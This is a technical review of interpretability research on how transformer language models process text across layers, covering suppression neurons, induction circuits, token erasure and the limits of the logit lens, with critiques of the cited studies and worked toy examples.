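In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose that models process text in four overlapping stages. The early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, the middle layers build features, later layers turn those features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result. They call the final stage residual sharpening and describe it as eliminating obsolete features that add noise. They studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

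The middle layers build features that are not yet predictions. Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, but the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions there.

Part of the evidence for the last stage comes from direct readout of neurons' output weights. Some neurons have almost no effect on most tokens and a strong effect on a few. Lad and colleagues call such a neuron a prediction neuron if the strong effects are mostly positive and a suppression neuron if they are mostly negative. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network, peak at about 85% of its depth and become rarer in the last tenth. Suppression neurons increase sharply near the end and outnumber prediction neurons. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer are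 prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the shares in GPT-2 and Pythia.

The division into prediction and suppression neurons is unreliable for models with gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both $u$ and $d$ does not change what a gated neuron does, but it reverses the neuron's effect on every token as computed from $d$ alone, so a prediction neuron is relabeled as a suppression neuron. Classifying a gated neuron correctly therefore also requires knowing whether its activation is usually positive or negative. For example, the output direction of one OLMo neuron opposes "when", but the neuron promotes the word whenever its activation is negative. This problem affects the Llama and Qwen models in the sample, but not GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no gates.

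Some evidence suggests that suppression neurons respond to the context. Lad and colleagues tried to predict from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best individual neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model itself. Gerstner and Schütze cite earlier work in which suppression neurons seemed to fire when a token from the set they suppress was plausible but not certain, which is when ruling out weak guesses would be useful.

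The most direct test was to run a block of five layers twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, the final prediction became more certain. Repeating layers at around 80–90% of the depth also improved results on standard benchmarks. These layers evidently sharpen predictions, but this does not show that they do so by suppression, because raising one token's logit by 2 gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering every other logit by 2.

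Lad and colleagues also found that MLP outputs grow towards the last layer, so the late MLPs have considerable influence. In the Llama and Qwen models, some of this growth could come from MLPs that cancel massive activations, unless the averages exclude the tokens with spikes. None of the three kinds of evidence shows that a particular feature stored by an earlier layer was later removed. The results mostly concern output tokens, so they do not fully support describing the stage as eliminating obsolete features. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that a single layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

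### Why these results are compatible

The studies compare different pairs of things.

| Study | What it compares | Early-middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | A layer's actual output and the whole incoming stream | Mostly opposed, after a short positive phase | Mostly aligned |
| Gerstner and Schütze | A neuron's input and output weights | Mostly aligned | More often opposed |
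| Lad and colleagues | A neuron's output weights and the vocabulary | Few strong effects on particular tokens | Promotion of tokens, then more suppression |

Both studies in the first two rows include Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in models cannot explain their disagreement. In the early-middle layers, much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between weights and activations. Enrichment neurons weakly oppose what they read when their gates are closed, and most gates in the middle layers are closed, so a layer full of these neurons can oppose the stream. If most gates are also closed in the late layers, depletion neurons there would weakly reinforce what they read, which would help explain the positive cosine. No one has yet tested this by adding up the neurons' actual outputs in the late layers.

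The late results can also agree without any such reversal, because a layer can strengthen most of the stream while removing one direction from it. Suppose the stream is (10, 2, 1), where the first entry supports the token "instead", the second supports "again", and the third holds a fact that doesn't affect any token's score. A late MLP adds (3, −2, 0), giving (13, 0, 1). The update's cosine with the incoming stream is 0.70, so it counts as reinforcement under the first method. But the neuron that wrote the −2 is a depletion neuron, because its input and output weights are opposed, and also a suppression neuron, because it lowers the score of "again".

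The stored fact remains after this update because suppressing a token is a different operation from removing stored content. A neuron can also push the score of "again" below zero when no earlier component has written anything that raises it, so there is nothing to remove. Conversely, a layer could delete the stored fact without directly changing any token's score.

Late layers might remove the embedding of the current token, since the residual stream must end up predicting the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and checked whether the five top-ranked tokens included the current or the next token. The current token matched in the early layers, neither matched well in the middle, and the next token became the better match at around layer 17 of 26. In an article about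 the Fourier transform, the stream at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21 onwards. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar switch at somewhat different depths.

Dilution alone could produce this switch, and it would also lower the cosines with the current token's embedding that Lys and colleagues measured.

They then trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters that could shrink the incoming stream before adding a layer's output:

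$$x_{\ell+1} = \alpha x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell))$$

When the model could learn where to shrink the stream, it learned to do so at the last layer, and its scores on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Lys and colleagues interpret this as reducing interference from the current token. But shrinking the stream at the last layer has the same effect as enlarging what that layer adds, because the final normalization removes the stream's overall length. This dilutes all older content equally, so the small gain does not show that the current token was interfering.

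### Late suppression of a correct count

Two studies from 2026 follow competing answers through the layers on specific tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The 10,000 prompts were split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

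The models nevertheless contained information about the count. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the count from the stream and tested them on words not used in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers and above 80% at the last token of the word. It fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Some of the information therefore does not reach that position, which is a separate problem from suppression.

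Datta and colleagues located suppression by using the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one, over about 100 wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-last MLP increased this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added 7.5 points, while the second-last MLP and the last layer's attention added almost nothing. They conclude that a few late components override the correct count.

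The measure alone cannot support that conclusion, because the gap also grows when a layer only raises the probability of the wrong answer. If the probability of "1" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while that of the correct "2" stays at 0.2, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Some growth was also guaranteed, because the sample contained only wrong answers. The gap therefore had to be positive at the end, and it must be small in any layer that gives both answers almost no probability. The informative findings are that the gap opens late and that different components open it in the two models.

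An activation-patching experiment gives better evidence of suppression. Datta and colleagues changed the word or letter in a prompt, then inserted single activations from the original prompt to see which ones restored the original answer. Inserting the activation of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model further from that answer, by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. On the original prompt, then, this head's output reduces the model's preference for the correct count. Datta and colleagues say the head is in the final layer, which they number 32, but the model has 36 layers. They used only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count, so in these cases the head weakened the right answer but did not prevent it.

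*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) suggests a different explanation for such errors. For multiple-choice questions, it counts how many of a layer's attention heads favour each option. In a 28-layer model, when the final answer was correct, the right option led from about 68% of the depth, and 22 of 28 heads favoured it at 82%. When the answer was wrong, the late heads mostly did not converge on one option. The letter-counting models may similarly give a default answer because the count never reaches the end of the prompt in a usable form. That would fit Qwen's constant answer of "1" and Llama's nearly random answers.

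### Late rescue from a wrong preference

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, describes the opposite case, in which models lean towards a wrong answer in the middle layers and later correct it. The main test consists of 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in an element that reverses the answer, such as a negation. For each prompt and layer, Deng uses the logit lens to compute the margin, the logit of one candidate answer minus that of the other. The measure is the difference between the two prompts' margins:

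$$\mathrm{DiD}(\ell) = \mathrm{margin}_a(\ell) - \mathrm{margin}_b(\ell)$$

Taking the difference cancels any general preference for one of the two words. For example, if the final margins are 3 and −2, the difference is 5 and the model distinguishes the prompts correctly. If the margins at a middle layer are 0.5 and 1.2, the difference is −0.7, which points to the wrong answers. The deepest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the network's depth is the "wrong-dip".

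Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly. Because the dip is the largest reversal over many layers, a trajectory that fluctuates randomly around zero would also have one. Random fluctuation is a less likely explanation for some models, because their middle-layer states made the model favour the wrong answer when Deng moved them into a neutral prompt. In Llama-3-8B, however, the dip almost vanished in this test, falling from 0.72 with the logit lens to 0.023, so most of what the lens showed for that model was probably an artefact.

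To test whether late layers perform the rescue, Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers, about four layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the errors were concentrated among pairs with large dips, as the account predicts. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% changed to a wrong answer, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On another task, which tests understanding of who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

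These results support a late rescue for a minority of pairs. In most cases, the model still gave the right answer without its last layers, so the correction must already have happened. In the same work, the last layer at which the preference pointed the wrong way was, on average, about 52% of the way through the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 44% of the way through base Llama-3-8B. The correction this account calls "late" therefore often happens just after the middle of the network, close to where Csordás and colleagues saw predictions begin to form.

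Large dips might mark difficult pairs that any damage would flip. Deng partly answers this objection by storing the weights at lower precision, which introduces small errors at every depth. The size of the dip did not predict which pairs failed after this change, but it did predict failures after the removal of half the MLP channels in middle layers. The vulnerability is therefore not confined to the layers that supposedly perform the rescue.

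The experiment also doesn't show that late layers remove the wrong preference from the stream. They could leave it in place and add stronger support for the right answer, and deleting their contributions would have the same effect in both cases. The projection ratio of the later contributions onto whatever vector produced the wrong preference could distinguish the two.

A late change in the prediction also does not by itself show that a model has overridden a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines how models choose between plus and minus signs in two kinds of mathematical problem, including determinants. The late MLPs' direct contributions to the chosen sign rise at the same layers whether the sign is right or wrong. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) similarly finds that in models that process both images and text,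 predictions change abruptly at similar depths for right and wrong answers, and only the direction of the change differs. In 85% of the wrong answers to conflicting inputs, the late change was towards the text.

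## What early attention heads compute

The best-understood early attention heads write facts about a token's surroundings rather than guesses about the next token. These facts include which token came before the current one, whether the current token has occurred already, where it is in the text, and which word it belongs to. Later heads and MLPs use these facts to find relevant positions and recognize words.

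### Heads that attend by position or by identity

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. Its attention depends on position and not on content, so its weights have to express "one step back" through a dot product. Elhage and colleagues explain how this can work in models that give each position its own vector. Suppose two entries of that vector at position $i$ are $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. If the query matrix rotates them by $-\omega$, the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is

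$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i - 1 - j)\big)$$

which is largest at $j = i - 1$. The cosine also peaks at regular distances further back, but several frequencies together leave one clear maximum. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys themselves by an angle proportional to their position, so the score depends directly on the distance between two tokens.

Some heads do almost nothing else. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared each head's attention to the previous token with its average attention to other positions. In each of three models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one head stood out, with ratios between about 24,000 and 82,000. On a text of 256 tokens, a ratio of 24,000 means that about 99% of the attention goes to the previous token. (The formula in the paper would cap the ratio at about 255, so these values must come from the attention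 that the heads actually paid to other positions.)

In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found most previous-token heads in the first four layers, but the strongest one in OLMo 1B is in the twelfth of 16 layers.

Other heads attend by position less strictly. One head in a one-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues attends to either the current token or the previous one. L0H2, the head in GELU-4L whose output later heads erase, may be a positional head too.

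A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. It can work in the first layer without help from other heads, because the two tokens have identical embeddings and suitable query and key matrices give identical embeddings a high score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team mentions in a 2023 post that GPT-2 Small has such a head in its first layer. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-2 Small uses duplicate-token heads in a circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, so it helps to mark the second "John" as a repeat.

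### The induction circuit step by step

The induction circuit uses a previous-token head to continue a repeated sequence. Given "A B ... A", it predicts B. For example, if A and B are at positions 3 and 4 and A appears again at position 9, the circuit predicts B for position 10. This description leaves out normalization.

At position 4, the previous-token head attends to position 3. It reads A's embedding $e_A$ and adds $p_A = W_O W_V e_A$ to the stream, which now contains both $e_B$ and $p_A$.

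At position 9, a head in a later layer computes a query from $e_A$ and compares it with the keys of the earlier positions. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are this later head's matrices, the score for position 4 is

$$(W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K p_A)$$

The second term is large because, for most tokens, the later head's query for a token resembles the key it makes from the previous-token head's copy of that token. A position therefore gets a high score when the token before it matches the current one. If position 4 scores 8 and the other eight positions score 0, the softmax gives position 4 about 99.7% of the attention.

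The later head then reads $e_B$ through its value matrix and writes a vector at position 9 that raises B's logit.

Position 4 thus holds two vectors, $p_A$ and $e_B$. The later head uses $p_A$ to find the position and $e_B$ to determine what to copy. It turns $p_A$ into a single number, the attention score, so $p_A$ itself does not have to reach position 9, where the model predicts B, or resemble an output token. The circuit would work equally well if $p_A$ pointed in a different direction and the later head's key matrix changed to match.

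Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. They measured how strongly each second-layer head reads each first-layer head's output by multiplying their weight matrices and comparing the product's size with that for random matrices. Only one first-layer head mattered significantly, and only through the keys. A software bug affected the published diagram of these scores, which they later corrected. In a separate test that does not depend on the diagram, they gave the model sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, even though such sequences have no grammar or familiar phrases that could produce the same behaviour.

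Some two-layer models also develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match more than one token. Elhage and colleagues mention another algorithm that works if the residual stream contains position vectors. A duplicate-token head at position 9 could copy the position vector of the earlier A, and a later head could use it in its query to attend to the token after that A. The early head's output would then contribute to a query instead of a key, and it still would not have to resemble an output token.

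Masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens and can use the text on both sides of a gap, also rely on early heads of this kind. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines six such models with two or three layers. In a representative run, replacing the output of either of two first-layer heads with its average hurt induction far more than doing the same to any other first-layer head. One attends from the gap to the token on its left, and the other to the token on its right. Replacing one head's output shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

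### How to establish what a head does

Researchers usually start by checking whether a head consistently attends to the same kind of position across varied text. Xu's screen covers six patterns: attention to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, to the token after that copy, to the first token, to the current token itself, and to the tokens two to five places back. A head receives a label if its attention to the target is at least 30 times its average attention elsewhere. On 256 tokens, a head can meet this threshold with as little as 11% of its attention on the target, so a label may describe only a small part of what the head does.

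Attention weights also overstate the importance of attention sinks. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the source token's value vector. The product is the size of the vector the head moves from that token.

The next step is to examine the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For a first-layer head that acts on the output directly, one can compute the effect of every source token on every output token as

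$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings. If most of the eigenvalues are positive, the head tends to raise the score of whatever token it attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied tokens. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

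For a previous-token head, the unembedding is the wrong matrix to end with. The relevant product runs through the later head's query and key matrices:

$$W_E^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (W_O W_V)\, W_E$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $W_O W_V$ to the early one. This product gives the later head's score for each pairing of a current token with a token before the source. In the two-layer model, its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, as expected if these heads match identical tokens.

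Ablation then tests whether the model depends on the head. Xu removed groups of previous-token heads and measured how often the model ranked B as the most likely next token in 2,000 sequences of the form "A B ... A".

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
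| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

These results fit the induction circuit, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. OLMo 1B solved only 20 of the 2,000 sequences before any heads were removed. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered accuracy almost as much. The random controls are also identical to those for a separate test that removed only three or four induction heads, so Xu may not have matched them to the larger groups. In Pythia 1B, the control is unstable. For a different group of heads, nine random selections gave accuracies between 0.65% and 36%, so removing random heads sometimes made the model much better at the task.

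Removing heads one at a time can fail to reveal a group of heads that share a function. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered induction accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a more recent open model, Qwen3-4B, as it infers a rule from examples in its prompt. The paper ablated each of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers, one at a time, at the position of the final question, and none qualified as part of the circuit. Removing the four with the largest effects reduced the margin by at most 0.06, but removing all the unnamed heads in these layers reduced it by up to 0.29. The paper attributes this larger effect to heads that jointly compute the question's class, and treats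 their result as the circuit's input. The test covered only the position of the question, so it does not show whether previous-token heads matter at the examples.

Finally, path patching can identify which components use a head's output. Researchers replace the output with its value from another prompt, but only in the input to one later head, and measure how the answer changes. If they replace it only in the input to the later head's keys, they can tell whether the early head determines where the later head attends. Janiak and colleagues used the same logic when they cut the path from L0H2 to the heads that erase its output. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies path patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen models. In one of its circuits, heads L11H12 and L12H3 pass information about a rule's condition to L19H12. These heads are in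 the middle of the network, so the result illustrates the method but adds little about the earliest layers.

Even a careful procedure can go wrong if it assumes that each head does only one thing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that can span several heads. The model's clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most heads in that layer share one part of the query matrix that drives attention to recent tokens. Removing this part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them.

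The same part also helps heads, including L1H1, attend to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The heads in the layer mostly read different directions of the stream, which may let them carry more information from the preceding token than one head could. In this model, "previous-token head" describes L1H1's most visible behaviour, but several heads carry information from the preceding token.

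### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A model can recognize the whole word only at its last piece, and only if attention has brought information about the earlier pieces there.

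Lad and colleagues looked for heads that combine the tokens of a word, which they call subjoiner heads. They used 16-token inputs whose last four tokens either formed a word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate", or did not. In Pythia 2.8B, head L2H5 attends from the last token of a word most strongly to its first token and less to those in between, whereas a previous-token head would attend most to the token just before. The pattern did not appear when the last four tokens did not form a word.

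Lad and colleagues say that heads like L2H5 contribute only to building multi-token words. The attention pattern alone cannot establish that, because it does not show what L2H5 does in other text, what it copies, or whether the model recognizes long words less well without it.

### How local the early layers are

Joining word pieces requires only nearby tokens, so early layers might attend mainly to the last few positions, while later layers use more distant context. Lad and colleagues measured the average share of attention that each layer gives to nearby tokens, including the previous five. This share is high in early layers and falls with depth.

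Part of this decline may come from attention sinks rather than longer-range reading. In the models that Xu tested, no head in the first two layers attended mainly to the first token, but 54–78% of all heads did in the three models with about a billion active parameters. When a deeper head attends mainly to the first token, its share of nearby attention falls even though it moves little information from far away. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors would help distinguish attention sinks from longer-range reading.

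Google DeepMind's team hypothesized that the first 10–20% of layers process mostly local text and that context from more than about ten tokens back enters later. To test this without looking at attention, the team ran the model on full passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and on only the last few tokens of each passage. It compared the two residual streams at the final token, layer by layer, after subtracting the average stream to remove the direction that all tokens share.

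With only five tokens of context, the streams were much more similar in the early layers than in the later ones. The similarity fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and it usually remained below 1 with ten tokens of context, so some distant information enters early. The team called this a "soft specialisation". It suggested squaring the cosine to interpret it, so a similarity of 0.9 means the two streams share about 81% of their content.

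Nearby tokens already affect the stream in the first layer. The team tested whether the high early similarity arose simply because a token's own embedding dominates the stream before the layers have added much. They cut the context to the current token and a beginning-of-text token, and even after the first layer, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens. This contradicts Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token only, which they offered to explain why deleting that layer ruins every model they tested.

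The result also varied by token type. After the first layer, the streams at ordinary words and word pieces were almost the same with ten tokens of context as with the full passage. They differed more at common words such as "the" and "of", and most at punctuation. The team suggests that the model must assemble word pieces before it can do much else with them, whereas commas and common words are clear from the start, so the model can begin gathering distant information there in the first layer. It also suggests that an early full stop or line break sometimes becomes an attention sink, and that shortening the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one. In that case, the difference would be partly a side effect of the test.

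A reader objected that the published graph does not show specialization by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens of context fall in the same layers, almost in parallel. If the model took in nearby context before distant context, the ten-token curve should start to fall later. The reader concluded that layers 0 to 10 gradually take in context from all distances, with nearby tokens having a larger effect. The reply was that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the claim is that early layers attend less often to tokens 100 positions back. Parallel curves at five and ten tokens are consistent with that claim. The reader answered that the graph should then have included longer contexts, and suggested measuring how far each head attends.

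The objection seems right about what the graph can establish. The ten-token curve reflects everything more than ten tokens away, and it falls mostly in the early layers, so a good deal of that more distant context enters there. Comparing contexts of 50 and 100 tokens would test the team's narrower claim. Lad and colleagues' measurements are close to the statistic the reader wanted and support the idea that early layers favor nearby tokens, but they average over heads and include attention sinks. Together, the two experiments support the claim that nearby tokens have a strong influence in early layers, but not that these layers finish local processing before distant information arrives.

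### Token erasure at the end of words

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to information about word pieces once it reaches the end of a word. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that identify a token from the residual stream, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile. Each probe used a single layer to identify the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one.

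The probes for earlier tokens are particularly relevant to attention heads because a token's embedding contains only its own identity. Any information in the stream about the token before it must have come through attention. If a probe at "astern" can identify "he", an earlier head has copied that information there.

The main test used names that were the subjects of factual statements, with 5,063 prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and 5,495 that Llama 3 answered correctly. At the last token of these names, the probes became much worse at identifying the current and preceding tokens in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern at the last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia, using about 81,000 examples for Llama 2 and 92,000 for Llama 3. They call this effect token erasure.

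Several comparisons suggest that the effect is tied to the ends of words and names. It was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. At single-token names, probes for the preceding token were close to 100% accurate. Across ordinary text from the Pile, information about current and previous tokens also faded, but more gradually. Feucht and colleagues checked whether the probes had simply seen too few names in training and found that names and other sequences were about equally rare in the training data.

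They then tried to use erasure to find the units that a model treats as words. For a sequence of $n$ tokens ending at position $q$, their score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1 + 2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t}\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

where $t$ runs over the sequence and $\delta(t,i)$ is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign is positive if that token belongs to the sequence and negative if it lies outside.

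On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and about 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words or named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into multiple tokens, and some of the sequences picked out for Llama 3 were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". But the score found less than 2% of the multi-token words and entities for either model, so it detects words poorly even if the probing result is sound.

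The score measures erasure, but it also rises when the probes get better at identifying tokens outside the sequence. Without that improvement, a two-token sequence would score at most 0.4, even if its tokens became completely unreadable. The two-token sequence "storm" scored 0.716 in Llama 2 on text from the Pile, so much of its score must come from better identification of the surrounding tokens.

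In token erasure, probes show that token identity becomes harder to read in the form that most tokens use at that layer. Feucht and colleagues write that the pieces "may be overwritten" while the model forms a representation of the whole, but this has not been shown to be erasure in the causal sense, or even cancellation. A later component could have subtracted the token information. The model could also have re-encoded the pieces in a form that it uses only at the ends of words, which a probe trained on all kinds of tokens might not learn. Or large amounts of new content at these positions could have made the probe less accurate.

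Re-encoding seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, because the whole word usually determines its pieces. If the stream at "astern" represents "northeastern", it still implies that the previous token was "he", even if no linear probe can read that token directly. Datta and colleagues' letter-counting experiments also suggest this, since their classifiers could still read the count from a word's last token.

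Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first is to train probes only on the last tokens of multi-token words, which would show whether the pieces are still readable in a special form. The second is to measure the projection ratio of the residual stream onto the vector that an early head wrote about the preceding piece, which would show whether later layers subtract that vector or leave it in place.

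## Why direct readout misses early computation

Direct readout is poorly suited to finding the facts that early attention heads write for other components to use. A model with three dimensions can illustrate this.

Suppose two tokens have unembedding vectors that differ by (0, 0, 1), first minus second. Ignoring normalization, their logit difference is the third entry of the final stream. An early head writes (2, 0, 0). A later MLP detects this vector and adds (−2, 0, 4), so the final stream is (0, 0, 4) and the first token's logit is 4 higher than the second's.

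Direct readout measures what each component writes directly to the answer, so it gives the head a score of 0 and the MLP a score of 4. Ablation measures how much the answer depends on each component. Ablating the head removes all 4 logits, because the MLP then has nothing to detect and adds nothing. Ablating the MLP also removes 4 logits, so the two ablation effects add up to 8, although the model produced only 4.

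### Five causes and their signs

This example combines several effects that can also occur on their own, so the table shows variants of the toy model that separate them. All readouts are at the last token. In the fourth row, the later component writes its vector only because the head wrote first.

| Cause | Head writes | Later component adds | Readout just after the head | Final logit difference | Logits lost without the head |
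|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only through composition | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nearly orthogonal to the unembedding | (2, 0, 0) | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different coordinates at different depths | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancelled before the end | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Held at another token position | (0, 0, 2) at an earlier token | (0, 0, 2) at the last token | 0 | 2 | 2 |

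If a component's direct effect is near zero but ablating it greatly hurts the model's performance, that is a sign of composition, meaning that later components use its output. The previous-token head in the induction circuit shows this pattern, and path patching can identify the component that reads its output.

Whether a vector is orthogonal to the unembedding vectors depends on its direction, not on which components use it. A head that wrote (2, 0, 1) for the same MLP would have both a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 4, while an orthogonal vector may have no effect at all. An investigator can recognize orthogonality when a probe recovers the content but the probe's direction is no closer in cosine similarity to the relevant tokens' unembedding vectors than a random direction would be.

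Direct readout of such a vector still ranks every token, so the top tokens can look like a result when they are only noise. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 152,000 tokens, even a random vector has a cosine of about 0.07 with the best-matching token's vector, if the tokens' vectors point in unrelated directions.

If content has different coordinates at different depths, a probe trained on late layers fails on early ones, while a probe trained on the early layers succeeds. A single linear map fitted on some texts should also make early states readable on other texts. One example can't establish that the coordinates changed, because the third row of the table could equally show an MLP that reads a vector, cancels it and writes a new one. Distinguishing the two requires testing whether the later component carries the same content over in every text or computes something new from it.

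When later layers cancel early content, the projection ratio falls from about 1 to near 0. This is the only one of the five cases where the content is readable at first and unreadable later. Direct logit attribution still gives full credit to the head that wrote the content, which is how it produced false positives for L0H2 in GELU-4L.

To recognize content held at another position, one can patch the stream at different tokens. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, do this with short stories about family relationships. They change one relationship in a story so that the model's answer changes, then restore the original state at a single token and layer. If $d$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, the recovery is

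$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}$$

with negative values set to zero. For example, if $d$ is 3 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 2 after patching, the recovery is 0.8. While the information is still at the changed word, patching there restores the answer and patching the last token does not. Once attention has moved the information, the reverse is true.

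### Cancellation is sufficient at the end but unnecessary at the start

If later layers completely cancel a head's vector, a readout at the final layer won't detect it, whichever direction it points in. The information may still survive in another form. In the toy model, for example, the MLP writes its 4 units only because the head wrote its 2.

An early readout is different because the later components have not yet run. Just after the head writes (2, 0, 0), its score is 0 even though nothing has cancelled it. The MLP doesn't have to cancel it afterwards either. In the first row of the table, the final stream is (2, 0, 4), so the head's vector is intact. Its direct effect is still 0, but the answer depends on it entirely.

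A failed direct readout of an early layer is not evidence that later layers delete that layer's content. Correction between adjacent layers would also be too weak to explain the failure, because it would lower a readable score only slightly, not turn it into noise.

### Failures of the logit lens in older models

When nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 in 2020, the earliest layers sometimes decoded to shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and sometimes to nonsense, such as "Garland". They almost never decoded to the input token. At first, *interpreting GPT* took this to mean that the model discards its input immediately. An addendum qualified the claim after readers suggested comparing each layer with the input. This comparison showed that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

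One example in the post seems to involve content held at another position. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last layers. At the first "plasma", the word remained unusually readable throughout the network. Nostalgebraist was surprised that the model seemed to scramble an obvious repetition and recover it later. The induction circuit would explain this more simply, because the output of its early heads would not appear as "plasma" at the position where the model predicts the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same pattern for induction tasks, where distributions are flat in early and middle layers and a specific prediction appears only in the last few.

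*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports worse failures in other models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a passage from a well-known abstract, even though this version of the lens runs the model's last layer before decoding. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers.

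When direct readout returns the input token, it may be reading the stream correctly. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a stream that still consists mostly of the token's embedding will tend to decode to that token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, yet its early layers rarely decode to the input token.

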